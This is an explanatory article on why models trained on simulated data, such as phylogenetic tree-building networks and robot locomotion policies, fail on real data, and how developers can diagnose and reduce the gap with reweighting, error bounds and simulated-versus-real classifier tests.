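# Why models trained on simulated data fail on real data, and how to reduce the gap

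## Training on simulations and using the model on real data

Machine learning models are usually trained on inputs paired with the right answers, called labels, but for some problems nobody has the labels. A biologist who wants a model that reconstructs evolutionary history from DNA would need thousands of groups of species whose true family trees are known, and such trees can almost never be observed (Baron, Amin and Wilson, 2026, *Deep Generative Models for Phylogenetic Inference with Complex Evolutionary Processes*). Natural selection in the distant past is also hidden. In robotics, the answers can be collected, but doing so is impractical because hardware is expensive, people must attend the trials, and trials are difficult to automate (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025, *The Reality Gap in Robotics*).

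Both fields use a simulator, a program that generates artificial cases by rule. Whoever runs the program knows the answer to every case it produces, and only computing time limits the supply. Mo and Siepel (2023), in *Domain-adaptive neural networks improve supervised machine learning*, call training on such data the simulate-and-train paradigm. Its weakness is that the model is trained on simulated data but used on real data. The training data come from a source distribution, here the simulator, while the data in use come from a target distribution, such as real sequences or a real robot. Any difference between the two distributions is a distribution shift, and a model that did well on the source may do badly on the target.

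### From a random tree to a trained network

A phylogenetic tree, or phylogeny, is a branching diagram of descent. Its leaves are present-day sequences, its forks are common ancestors, and its branch lengths measure evolutionary change. Researchers infer the tree from a multiple sequence alignment, which arranges related DNA or protein sequences in rows so that corresponding positions share a column. The number of possible trees grows rapidly with the number of sequences, from three unrooted trees for four sequences to about 3 × 10^74 for fifty.

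Simulating an alignment requires a substitution model, which gives the probability that one letter of a sequence replaces another over evolutionary time. In the simplest, the Jukes-Cantor model, the ancestral sequence is random, and each position changes independently along every branch of the evolutionary tree, with all replacements equally likely. Real sequences also gain and lose stretches of letters. These insertions and deletions, called indels, appear as gaps in an alignment.

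Simulation provides known answers, and it also lets a network use more realistic models of evolution than conventional methods can. Conventional methods score a tree by its likelihood, the probability that the model would produce the observed alignment on that tree. Calculating it requires summing over every possible set of ancestral sequences, and the standard shortcut works only if positions evolve independently. Baron and colleagues explain that the likelihood becomes intractable if the mutation rate at one position depends on its neighbours, or if blocks of five letters sometimes drop out, but that these processes are still easy to simulate.

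*Likelihood-free inference of phylogenetic tree posterior distributions* (Blassel, Sauvage and colleagues, 2025) presents Phyloformer 2, a tree-building network trained on simulated protein sequences. The team first drew a tree with 50 leaves from a birth-death process, in which lineages split and die out at random. The program AliSim then evolved protein sequences along the branches under the LG substitution model, a standard table of amino acid replacement rates, with eight classes of faster and slower positions. It also added insertions and deletions at a rate of 0.002 each. The team chose the insertion and deletion settings so that gaps would fill about 10% of an average alignment, which they considered consistent with real data. The appendix lists 7,966,499 training trees, while the main text gives about 1.3 million. The simulations took about 1,450 hours of processor time, and the main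 training run took about 62 hours on four graphics processors.

The network outputs a posterior distribution, which gives a probability for each possible tree given the alignment. Training a network on simulations to produce such a distribution is called neural posterior estimation. The simulator draws a tree with its branch lengths, θ, from a prior p(θ), and then draws an alignment, x, from p(x | θ). The network defines a distribution q(θ | x), and training adjusts the network's weights to maximise the average of log q(θ | x) over the simulated pairs. If the network is flexible enough and the search for weights succeeds, q converges to the true posterior p(θ | x).

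The posterior is "true" only under the simulator's assumptions. It is proportional to p(θ) p(x | θ), and the simulator's author chose both factors. A perfectly trained model correctly infers which trees probably produced an alignment if evolution works as it does in the simulator.

In the last step, the user supplies a real alignment and the network returns a tree, which takes about 0.6 seconds for 50 sequences. Nothing in this step tests whether the alignment resembles the training examples. A likelihood method also assumes a model of evolution and errs when that model is wrong, but it analyzes each alignment from scratch, so there is no training set for the alignment to differ from.

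### Training a policy in a simulated environment

Reinforcement learning has a parallel procedure. An agent observes the state of an environment, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. The rule it uses to choose actions is called its policy. An episode is one run of the task, and the goal of training is to find the policy with the highest return, which is the total reward expected over an episode. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) adds the context, which is whatever stays fixed during an episode but may differ between episodes, such as the friction of the floor or the layout of a game level.

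Two studies of humanoid robots suggest that a simulator can be imperfect and still good enough for training. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, trained walking policies for two humanoid robots on a single graphics card, with thousands of simulated copies running in parallel. They needed fewer than ten reward terms, including one for matching a commanded speed and one for staying upright. During training, they varied friction, mass and control delay and pushed the simulated robots at intervals. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Push the Limit*, used 32,768 simulated environments for about 15 hours. A lightened version of their 1.8-metre robot then ran 100 metres in 14 seconds with no further training on hardware.

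Control is harder than tree-building in one respect, because a policy's actions determine what it observes next. A small error can put the robot in states that training seldom covered, where it makes larger errors. *Physical AI* (2026) calls this amplification in closed loop. Because training rewards high scores in simulation, it can also produce a policy that succeeds only because of the simulator's mistakes. Aljalbout and colleagues stress this danger.

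Roboticists can see when a policy trained in simulation fails, because it fails when they deploy it. Seo and colleagues describe the normal routine as a cycle of deploying the policy, seeing what goes wrong, correcting the simulator, and training again. *Software Engineering for Robotics* (2024) says field testing remains the gold standard in robotics. Researchers who infer phylogenies get no such signal, since a wrong phylogeny looks much like a right one.

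### What an ordinary test score measures

The usual way to test a model is to train it on part of the labelled data and score it on the rest. This test assumes that the training and test data are independent draws from the same distribution. In *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, Kouw and Loog (2018) state that a model predicts new cases accurately if its training data were an unbiased sample of the distribution those cases come from.

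The source error is the model's average error on data from the simulator, and the target error is its average error on real data. The user needs to know the target error, but a held-out set from the simulator estimates only the source error, and a larger set just makes that estimate more precise. Suppose evolution follows different rules in two worlds, and biologists in both train the same network on data from the same simulator. They get the same test score, though the network may work on real data in one world and fail in the other, so they can't tell from the score which world they are in.

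Held-out simulations are still useful for detecting memorisation. In Procgen, a suite of computer-generated games that Kirk and colleagues use as their running example, a policy trains on 200 levels of a game and is then tested on the full range of levels from the same generator. A policy that has memorised the 200 levels will do badly on this test, but one that relies on a quirk of the generator will not, because the test levels share that quirk.

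Braichenko, Borges and Kosiol (2025), in *Phylogenetic Methods Meet Deep Learning*, describe a typical workflow in which the same type of simulated data is used for both training and testing. Mo and Siepel examined how much such tests can overstate a model's performance by using a second, more complex simulator as a substitute for real data. Their network for detecting natural selection did considerably better on held-out data from its own simulator than on data from the second one. Errors in the gene genealogies that the network takes as input also contributed to that drop. The training simulator supplies exact genealogies, but with observed sequences they have to be inferred.

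### How source and target can differ

Write p_S(x, y) for the joint distribution of inputs x and answers y in the source, and p_T(x, y) for the target. Either one factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y)

The standard kinds of shift differ in which factor changes.

In covariate shift, the frequency of the inputs changes, so p_S(x) ≠ p_T(x), while p(y | x) stays the same. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) gives the example of a learned traffic-light controller whose input is the number of vehicles in each lane. When traffic grows, the controller receives counts that were rare in training. Baron and colleagues isolated covariate shift in a biological test. They trained networks under the Jukes-Cantor model and ran them on eight real data sets and on simulated ones of the same dimensions. They compared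 both sets of results with the posterior that an established sampling program computed under the same model, so the correct answer for any given alignment was fixed and only the alignments differed. The networks came closer to that posterior on the simulated data.

In label shift, the labels occur at different frequencies in the simulated and real data, so p_S(y) ≠ p_T(y), while p(x | y) stays the same. Mo and Siepel trained a network to recognise selective sweeps, the traces left when a beneficial mutation spreads quickly through a population. A simulator can produce equal numbers of sweeps and neutral regions, but researchers can't set the proportion in a real genome. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of sweeps and wrongly flags 10% of neutral regions. On balanced data, 90% of its flags are correct. If only 10 regions in 1,000 are sweeps, it flags 9 of them along with 99 neutral regions, so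 about 8% of its flags are correct. A robot's slip detector would have the same problem if it were trained on equal numbers of slips and firm steps and then used on dry concrete, where slips are rare.

Concept shift is a change in p(y | x), the relation from input to answer. For example, harmful mutations tend to disappear from a population and take nearby genetic variation with them, a process called background selection. If a simulator omits this process, a local dip in diversity is good evidence of a sweep in the simulated data, but in a real genome background selection can cause the same dip without a sweep. For a robot, the answer is the right action, which can change as the battery drains. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that a falling voltage lowers the torque the motors can deliver, so a command that once kept the robot upright in a given posture may no longer do so.

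Real cases rarely involve only one type of shift. Covariate shift and label shift are popular assumptions partly because they make computation easy, but *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) reports the criticism that neither is sufficient alone for common problems. The two can also occur together. The distinctions are still useful because they separate problems that more simulation can fix from those it can't. More examples of heavy traffic will help the traffic-light controller, but more simulations without background selection will only reinforce the misinterpretation of a dip in diversity.

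A simulator is misspecified when no setting of its parameters reproduces the process that generated the real data. For example, most robot simulators treat the robot's links as perfectly rigid, but real links bend and vibrate under load, and no value of mass or friction can reproduce that. A wrong friction value is not misspecification in this sense, because a better measurement can correct it.

Phyloformer 2 has a similar problem with gaps. Its simulator records exactly where each insertion and deletion fell, so every gap in the training alignments agrees with the tree. Real alignments come from programs that misplace some gaps, and Blassel and colleagues attribute the network's weaker results on two collections of real proteins to this difference. Raising the simulator's indel rate would not remove it, because the added gaps would also be correct. Mo and Siepel use the term more broadly,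 for any mismatch between simulated and real data, including wrong parameter values. The narrow sense covers only mismatches that tuning cannot fix.

### What the developer knows about the target

The choice of remedy depends on how much data the developer has from the target domain, the real setting where the model will be used, before deployment. Domain adaptation uses target data, usually unlabelled, alongside the labelled simulations. This suits genetics, where real sequences are plentiful but the histories that produced them are unknown. Domain generalisation assumes the developer has no target data and knows at most what kind of variation to expect. The developer then trains a model intended to work across that variation.

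In zero-shot transfer, a model is used in a new setting without any further training there. Kirk and colleagues use a stricter definition that also forbids any data from the test environments, which rules out domain adaptation. Zero-shot transfer does not require a distribution shift. The Procgen test is zero-shot even though the same generator produces its training and test levels, whereas a robot trained in simulation and used in the real world faces both a new setting and a new distribution.

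Anyone building or relying on a model trained on simulations first has to consider how the simulated data may differ from the real data. For robots, *Physical AI* distinguishes errors in the dynamics, sensor readings, range of situations covered and definition of success. It advises identifying the gap before changing anything, because each kind of error needs a different remedy. For phylogenies, the possible differences include the substitution model, indels, alignment program and tree shapes.

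The developer can then check the simulator against real data, for instance by testing whether a classifier can tell the two apart. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap, which is the difference between the simulated and real environments, from the performance gap, which is the difference in how well a given policy does in each. A robust policy can have a small performance gap despite a large reality gap. The developer therefore has to estimate accuracy on real data separately, using a few real examples with known answers where they exist and indirect evidence where they don't. Theory offers upper bounds on the error on real data, based on the error on simulated data and a measure of the shift between the two. The developer needs this estimate before choosing whether to correct the simulator, widen the range it covers, adapt the model to real data, or go back to a conventional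 method.

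## Predicting how much error a shift can cause

The damage from a shift depends on how far it moves the model's work towards cases that the model gets wrong. Take a classifier that reads a DNA alignment and decides whether two particular species are each other's closest relatives. Suppose it errs on 2% of low-divergence alignments, whose sequences still resemble one another, and on 30% of high-divergence ones, where repeated substitutions at the same positions have erased much of the evidence. The simulator produces the two types in a ratio of 90 to 10, but real alignments come in a ratio of 40 to 60. The two error rates are then:

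source error = 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%

target error = 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 30% = 18.8%

This is pure covariate shift. The classifier's error rate on each type of alignment is unchanged, but its overall error rate has nearly quadrupled because the hard type is now common.

### Reweighting the simulated examples

A developer can arrive at the 18.8% without knowing a single real answer. The method is importance weighting, which multiplies the error on each simulated example by the ratio w(x) = p_T(x) / p_S(x). Let L(x) be the model's average error on input x. Under covariate shift L(x) is the same in both distributions, so

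Σ p_T(x) L(x) = Σ p_S(x) w(x) L(x)

The left side is the target error, and the right side is an average over simulated data. In the example, the weights are 0.4 / 0.9 = 0.44 for low-divergence alignments and 0.6 / 0.1 = 6 for high-divergence ones. Among 1,000 simulated alignments, the classifier makes 18 errors on the 900 low-divergence ones and 30 on the 100 high-divergence ones. After weighting, these count as 8 and 180, which gives a target error of 188 in 1,000.

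Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because it then depends mostly on 100 examples. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², which here is 1,000² / (900 × 0.44² + 100 × 6²), or about 265. The standard error of the estimate is about 2.8 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for 1,000 labelled alignments drawn directly from the target.

If the developer can still run the simulator, generating 400 easy alignments and 600 hard ones is better than weighting. Weighting is more useful when simulation is slow or the data set is fixed. Both methods require the developer to know the real proportions. Counting two types of alignment is easy, but nobody can reliably estimate a ratio of densities over all possible alignments, so in practice developers calculate weights from a few summary features, and the weights correct only for differences in those features.

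Weighting also fails where p_S(x) is zero, because the source has no examples there to weight. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) describes a severe case. The simulator was a neural network trained on 10,000 recorded rows of data from a four-legged robot, and the recordings included no falls. In the rebuilt single-network simulators, at most 0.2% of 512 imagined episodes ended in a fall. Policies trained in them fell in all 80 episodes when real physics replaced the learned model. These simulators had been accurate on held-out recordings, but those contained no falls either.

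Suppose that real high-divergence alignments also follow different rules, perhaps because a substitution at one position affects its neighbours, and that the classifier errs on 45% of them. The target error becomes 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 45% = 27.8%. The weighted estimate stays at 18.8%, because the weights reflect only how common each type is and the error rates still come from the simulator. The different rules might also change other features of the alignments, and weights based on those features could then account for part of the change. But if the same alignment implies one tree under the simulated rules and another under the real ones, no weighting of inputs can reveal the difference.

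### When covariate shift does lasting harm

Even a well-trained model might have an error of 18.8%. If high-divergence alignments have lost the information needed to recover the tree, the best possible model will also get many of them wrong. Training on the wrong mix does avoidable harm only if the resulting model is worse than one trained on the right mix.

Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, worked out when this happens for models fitted by maximum likelihood. If some parameter setting expresses the true relation from input to answer, unweighted fitting is optimal for the target once the data set is large enough. If no setting does, the optimal weight in large samples is the density ratio w(x). For moderate samples, the best weighting lies between no weighting and full weighting, because full weights add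 noise.

Tian (2024) gives an argument for the favourable case in *Lecture 3*. For any input x, the true parameters have the lowest expected log loss, because the excess loss of any other parameters is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is never negative. Parameters that are best for every input are also best for any mixture of inputs, so changing the mixture cannot change the optimum.

A small calculation shows the unfavourable case. Let x take the values 0, 1 and 2, and let the true relation be y = x². These values occur 45%, 45% and 10% of the time in the source, and 10%, 45% and 45% of the time in the target. The best straight line for the source predicts 3.05 at x = 2, where the true value is 4, and its mean squared error on the target is 0.49. If the source examples are weighted to match the target frequencies, the best line predicts 3.79 at x = 2 and its target error falls to 0.19.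 The weights matter because a straight line cannot fit all three points. A model with a squared term fits them exactly, with or without weights.

Even a model that can represent the true relationship between inputs and outputs needs source data that cover the target. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) shows that when such a model is fit by maximum likelihood to n source examples, its excess loss on the target is roughly proportional to Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / n. Here I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices, which measure how much information source and target inputs provide about each parameter. If target predictions depend on a parameter that source inputs barely constrain, the trace is large and the developer needs far more source data. The paper also proves that no other method can achieve a better rate in general.

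Neural networks are flexible enough that they often seem to meet the first condition, though the theory is less settled for them. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) notes that most results on unweighted fitting assume the model class contains the truth, and that systematic studies of misspecified, over-parameterised models were missing. For a network trained on simulations, coverage is usually the bigger concern, but it is also easier to fix because the developer decides what to simulate.

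### An upper bound on the target error

Importance weighting requires the relation from input to answer to stay fixed. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a bound that does not. It applies to yes-or-no classifiers from some class H, such as all linear classifiers on a given set of features. For every model h in H,

target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½ d(S, T) + λ

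The source error is the ordinary test error on simulated data. The divergence d(S, T) measures how the two input distributions differ, counting only differences that matter to models in H. Any two models in H disagree with each other at some rate on source inputs and at some rate on target inputs, and half of d is the largest difference between those two rates for any pair. Measuring disagreement requires no labels. The last term, λ, is the sum of the source and target errors of h*, the model in H for which that sum is smallest. If λ is large, no model in H works well on both distributions, and training on the source alone is unlikely to produce a model that works well on the target.

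The bound follows from three inequalities. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on the target. That disagreement rate is at most their disagreement rate on the source plus ½ d. Their disagreement rate on the source is at most the sum of their source errors.

For the alignment classifier, suppose H contains two models that agree on every low-divergence alignment and disagree on every high-divergence one. They disagree on 10% of source inputs and 60% of target inputs, so ½ d is at least 50 percentage points and the bound is at least 54.8% before adding λ. The actual error was 18.8%, and a coin toss would give 50%. The bound is so loose because it has to hold for the worst pair of models in H, while the trained model and h* may disagree on few inputs.

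The developer also cannot measure λ, because it includes the error of h* on the target, which can't be computed without target labels. Ben-David and colleagues remark that anyone with enough labelled target data to estimate λ accurately would not need to adapt a source model. But λ is the term that captures concept shift. If the rules for high-divergence alignments change but the alignments look the same, the source error and the divergence do not change, while the true error rises from 18.8% to 27.8%. Methods that match features across domains can reduce the measured divergence while λ increases undetected.

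Ben-David and colleagues tested the theory on Amazon reviews. They trained linear classifiers to recognise positive reviews of one type of product, then used them on reviews of clothing. They estimated the divergence by training another classifier to tell the two types of review apart. This estimate is a lower bound on the divergence in the theorem, but a guaranteed forecast would need an upper bound. For books and DVDs, the estimate alone was well above 1/2. They also left out the term that the theorem adds for sampling error when samples are finite. For 5,000 unlabelled reviews from each side and a linear model on 1,600 features, that term is about 9.7 at 95% confidence, although an error rate cannot exceed 1.

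The bound was better at ranking sources. Those further from clothing gave higher error on clothing, as the theory predicts. The bound also helped determine how much to rely on source data when some target labels were available. In a setting modelled on the review experiment, the theory implies that it is better to use only target data once there are more than 3,130 labelled target examples, however much source data there is. A developer can therefore use the divergence to choose between two simulators if λ is similar for both, but the bound is not an estimate of the expected error rate.

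Reducing the source error lowers the bound on the target error, but the target error may not fall. *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* (2026) reports on networks that estimate a spacecraft's orientation from images, trained on about 60,000 synthetic images and tested on photographs of a physical mock-up. More data and more features cut the rotation error on synthetic images from 1.65 to 1.03 radians. On photographs taken under a lamp that imitates direct sunlight, the error only went from 2.04 to 1.99 radians, a change of less than two standard deviations between training runs. Part of the problem was that the simulator modelled saturation in the camera's detector incorrectly.

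### Features that predict only in the source

Bounds treat the model as an arbitrary member of a class. Knowing what a particular model has learned to rely on helps predict how it will fail. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on test data from the training distribution but fails on data that differ systematically from it. In its toy example, a small network learns to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network easily classifies new images with the same arrangement, but does no better than guessing when the shapes appear elsewhere, because it has learned location instead of shape. A test set with the original arrangement can't reveal this, since classifying by location and classifying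 by shape both score perfectly on it.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) measured the effect on chest X-rays in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained networks on 20,000 patients, half from each of two hospital systems, and varied only how common pneumonia was at each. They scored the networks by AUC, the probability that a random patient with pneumonia ranks above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is chance. With pneumonia at 5% in both systems, the AUC was 0.739 on new patients from the same hospitals and 0.732 at a third. With rates of 9.9% and 0.1%, the AUC rose to 0.899 at the original hospitals but fell to 0.641 at the third.

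The networks could use the imbalance because the images contained signs of where they were taken. A network trained to identify the hospital system was right for more than 99.9% of images from the two training systems, helped by details such as the metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient. The third hospital had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the drop there from 0.732 to 0.641 is uncertain, but the gap between 0.899 and 0.641 is far too large to be chance. The shortcut also raised the ordinary test score, so a developer who chose the model by that score would have picked the one that depended most on the hospital.

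Models can take similar shortcuts with genetic data. *Obscured-ensemble models for genomic prediction* describes an experiment by Ubbens and colleagues in which a network predicted an individual's traits from the positions at which two genomes matched, without seeing which variants they carried. The network was presumably using relatedness, which predicts traits well within one breeding population but is little help in working out what any gene does. In *Transfer learning for T-cell response prediction*, a model had to predict which protein fragments provoke an immune response. Its AUC fell by 0.06 when the evaluation adjusted for the virus or other source of the fragments. Adjusting instead for the immune-system gene variant also lowered the AUC by 0.06, and adjusting for both lowered it by a further 0.07.

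*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) makes the idea more exact by splitting the input into a core part and a spurious part. The spurious part carries information about the answer that the core lacks during training, but adds nothing to the core in deployment. The hospital's token fits this definition, because an X-ray alone leaves some doubt about pneumonia and the token reduced that doubt in the training data. The location of the stars does not fit, even though the network used it, because shape alone settles the answer.

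LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved that this can happen in a small network under standard training. Their inputs are long strings of +1s and −1s. The right answer depends on whether the first two entries are equal, which the network can learn only by combining them. The third entry agrees with the answer in nearly every example. The network learns the third entry first, at an exponential rate. Once the network classifies most examples confidently, those examples contribute little to further training, and the true rule stays suppressed. As the strings grow longer, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut works and 0% on the exceptions. This happens with about as much data as the network would need to learn the true rule without the shortcut.

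The proof covers a two-layer network and requires exceptions to become vanishingly rare. LaBonte and Muthukumar found preliminary evidence that when exceptions stay at a fixed proportion, the network eventually learns the true rule too, but retains the shortcut. Simulated data often have few or no exceptions because a program can enforce a regularity every time, as with the perfectly placed gaps in Phyloformer 2's training alignments. Real data are messier and usually contain some counterexamples.

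### Models with equal source scores

With a shortcut like the hospital token, a model must use the wrong feature to get the best possible score on source data, so every well-trained model should have much the same fault. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe a different failure in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many models that have nearly equal source scores but behave differently elsewhere. Which model the developer gets then depends on an arbitrary choice, often the random seed, the number that fixes the initial weights and the order of the training examples.

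They illustrate this with a standard epidemic model in which β is the transmission rate and D is how long a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early data determine only that difference. For example, β = 0.3 per day with D = 10 days and β = 0.7 per day with D = 2 days both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, so they fit the first weeks equally well. But at the peak, about 30% of the population is infected at once in the first case and under 5% in the second. The early data cannot determine what happens later, even though the model is exactly right and the data have no noise.

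In their main image experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of the same image classifier, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and a copy's accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict its accuracy on pixelated ones. They found the same problem in genetic prediction, where they built 1,000 linear scores for predicting eye pressure from DNA, each using different representatives from clusters of nearly interchangeable variants. The scores performed similarly on British test subjects, but their ranking on those subjects had a correlation of only 0.135 with their ranking on non-British subjects.

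The effect persists in larger pretrained models. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy adapted a speech recogniser with two billion parameters to 460 hours of audiobook recordings six times, starting from the same trained weights but using different random seeds. Word error rates differed between seeds by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out audiobooks, but by up to 8.57 points on recordings from volunteers. The seed with the lowest error rate on audiobooks had the highest on the volunteer recordings. Adapting the model to 960 hours of more varied speech reduced, but did not eliminate, the seed's effect on error gaps between demographic groups.

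*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) suggests that training several copies of a model with different random seeds and keeping whichever does best on a shifted test set works only sometimes. For classifiers of handwritten digits, seeds that scored well for provable resistance to small image changes on one test set also did so on another, with correlations of at least 96.6%. For a set of Mars images, the correlation was as low as 31.1%. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) used simulation to show that variation between seeds also raises the evidence needed to claim that one method beats another. If a tree-building network wins on real data with one training run, its seed may be the reason.

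Retraining is slow but informative. Five more main training runs of Phyloformer 2 would take about 310 hours on four graphics processors. If the retrained copies agree on simulated alignments but disagree on real ones, the simulated data did not fully determine how the model should handle real data. D'Amour and colleagues saw this pattern in their image classifiers, pairs of which disagreed on about 25% of ordinary test images and on 51% of photographs of the same kinds of object in unusual settings. Agreement on real alignments is weaker evidence that the simulations are adequate, because all the copies may have learned the same shortcut.

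### Sorting the suspected differences

These results suggest a procedure to follow before retraining. The developer first lists every way the simulator is likely to differ from reality, including processes it omits and steps, such as alignment, that only real data go through. The developer then classifies each difference as covariate shift, label shift or concept shift, because each kind allows different remedies.

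| Suspected difference | Kind of shift | Remedies it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Real alignments are more divergent, but the simulator produces some like them | Covariate shift with coverage | Simulate the real mix, or reweight |
| A robot falls, but the training recordings contain no falls | Covariate shift without coverage | Collect or simulate the missing cases; reweighting cannot help |
| Selective sweeps are rarer in the genome than in training | Label shift | Correct the output probabilities for the real proportion |
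| The simulator omits background selection | Concept shift from misspecification | Add the process, or obtain real labelled cases |
| The battery weakens and the policy has no voltage reading | Concept shift | Add the reading to the input and vary voltage in training |

The last row shows that the kind of shift depends on what the model can observe. If the policy receives the voltage, a weak battery changes only the input, and training on a wider range of inputs can cover it.

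For label shift, the correction multiplies each output probability by p_T(y) / p_S(y) and rescales the results to sum to one. For the sweep detector described earlier, it lowers a reported probability of 90% to about 8%. With some real labels, the developer can also check how much of a drop in accuracy the changed class proportions explain. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) does this for fake-news detectors by matching the proportions of true and false stories before comparing scores. Any remaining loss reflects a weaker ability to tell the classes apart, which adjusting the proportions cannot restore.

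The developer can then estimate roughly how much error each item could cause. For covariate shift with coverage, the estimate requires only the error rate for each type of input and the real proportions of those types, as in the calculation that gave 18.8%. For a suspected concept shift, the developer can write the alternative rule into a second simulator and test the existing model on its output, repeating the test with several training seeds. If the error there is 27.8%, the developer has a range of plausible target errors and knows which assumption makes it that wide.

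## Checking whether simulated sequences resemble real ones

Developers can look for differences they haven't thought of by training a classifier to tell simulated alignments from real ones. If the classifier succeeds on alignments it wasn't trained on, the two sets differ, and the features it relies on may show how.

### The classifier test

The developer collects real alignments and simulates an equal number with matching lengths and numbers of sequences, so that the classifier cannot tell the sets apart by size alone. The developer then trains the classifier and tests it on held-out alignments from both sets. The usual score is balanced accuracy, which is the average of the proportions of real and simulated alignments labelled correctly. Guessing gives 0.5, even if one set is larger.

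Let A be the set of all alignments that the classifier labels real. Then

balanced accuracy = ½ + ½ [p_T(A) − p_S(A)]

where p_T(A) and p_S(A) are the probabilities that a real and a simulated alignment fall in A. A score of 0.97 means that these probabilities differ by 0.94. Like the divergence estimated from Amazon reviews, the score is only a lower bound on how far apart the two distributions are, apart from sampling error. A score of 0.5 means only that this classifier found no difference it could use.

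An older method, the posterior predictive test, compares one statistic at a time. As *The Expected Behaviors of Posterior Predictive Tests and Their Unexpected Interpretation* explains, the researcher fits a model to the observed data, simulates new data sets from the fitted model, and checks whether the observed statistic is unusual among the simulated values. This test can find only differences that affect the chosen statistic, whereas a classifier can combine many features.

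### Fifteen collections of simulated alignments

In *Simulations of Sequence Evolution*, Trost, Haag and colleagues (2023) applied the classifier test to the standard models of sequence evolution. Their real DNA alignments came from TreeBASE, a database of alignments from published studies, and their real protein alignments came from HOGENOM, a database of gene families. They inferred trees from these alignments by maximum likelihood, then used AliSim to simulate new sequences along those trees. They repeated this under increasingly complex models, producing seven collections of simulated DNA alignments and eight of simulated protein alignments.

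The team left indels out of twelve of the collections so that it could judge the substitution models separately. For these, it also deleted every position that had a gap in the real alignments. This shortened the DNA alignments by about 55% and left 7,637 of the original 9,460. There were 6,971 protein alignments.

The team built two classifiers independently. One used boosted trees, a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. Its input was 23 computed features, including the proportion of positions that never change, the branch lengths of an inferred tree, and six measures of how randomly substitutions are spread along the alignment. The other was a convolutional network that received only the proportion of each letter at each position. The team removed the first two positions of the real proteins because real proteins usually start with the amino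 acid methionine and simulated ones do not.

The table shows the balanced accuracy for the main collections. The general time-reversible (GTR) model gives each pair of DNA letters its own replacement rate. A profile is a set of amino acid frequencies typical of one kind of position. A mixture model draws a profile for each position from a fixed list.

| Simulated collection | Boosted trees | Convolutional network |
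|---|---|---|
| DNA, Jukes-Cantor | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| DNA, GTR | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| DNA, GTR with varying rates | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| DNA, GTR with varying rates and unchanging positions | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| The same, with real gap patterns copied in | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| The same, with simulated indels | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Protein, all replacements equally likely | 0.99 | 0.9996 |
| Protein, LG | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Protein, LG with 60 profiles | 0.98 | 0.99 |
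| Protein, LG with 256 profiles | 0.99 | 0.995 |
| Protein, LG with 256 profiles, varying rates and simulated indels | 0.99 | 0.996 |

The network's scores ranged from 0.93 to 0.9996, so it recognised every collection easily. The boosted trees had their lowest score, 0.77, on the DNA collection with real gap patterns, but the network scored 0.97 on the same alignments. A low score can therefore reflect a limited classifier. It can also reflect poor training. Trost and colleagues several times raised their networks' low accuracies by changing the learning rate, the number of filters or how the network pooled its features. A developer who gets a score near 0.5 should first confirm that the classifier can recognise a crude simulation, such as one under Jukes-Cantor.

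Both classifiers also did worse on alignments that contain little information about the tree. If a gene has barely changed, its sequences are nearly identical, and the alignment holds little more information than a single sequence would. Two simulators can therefore be compared fairly only on alignments with similar amounts of information.

### Which differences the classifiers used

The boosted trees' most important feature for 14 of the 15 collections was serial correlation, which measures how well the number of substitutions at one position predicts the number at the next. In real alignments, fast and slow positions tend to cluster, while in simulated ones they are spread too evenly. When the team retrained the boosted trees without the six randomness measures, the score fell from 0.89 to 0.65 for GTR with varying rates, and from 0.89 to 0.61 for the same model with unchanging positions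 added. Real alignments also had more unchanging positions than simulated ones, even when the simulation model had a parameter for them.

Amino acid composition alone was enough to distinguish simulated protein alignments from real ones. Logistic regression, a much simpler classifier, scored above 0.94 on the mixture models when given only each alignment's average amino acid frequencies. The same method scored 0.51 on DNA simulated under the most complex model without indels, so average composition did not help there.

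Adding simulated indels made simulated alignments easier to tell from real ones, raising the boosted trees' score on DNA from 0.89 to 0.94. Copying the gaps from real alignments instead lowered the score to 0.77. Substitutions in the real alignments were concentrated near the two ends, as they were in the collection with copied gaps but not in the one with simulated indels. The comparison with 0.89 is inexact because the collections with gaps used the full real alignments, while those without gaps used shortened ones.

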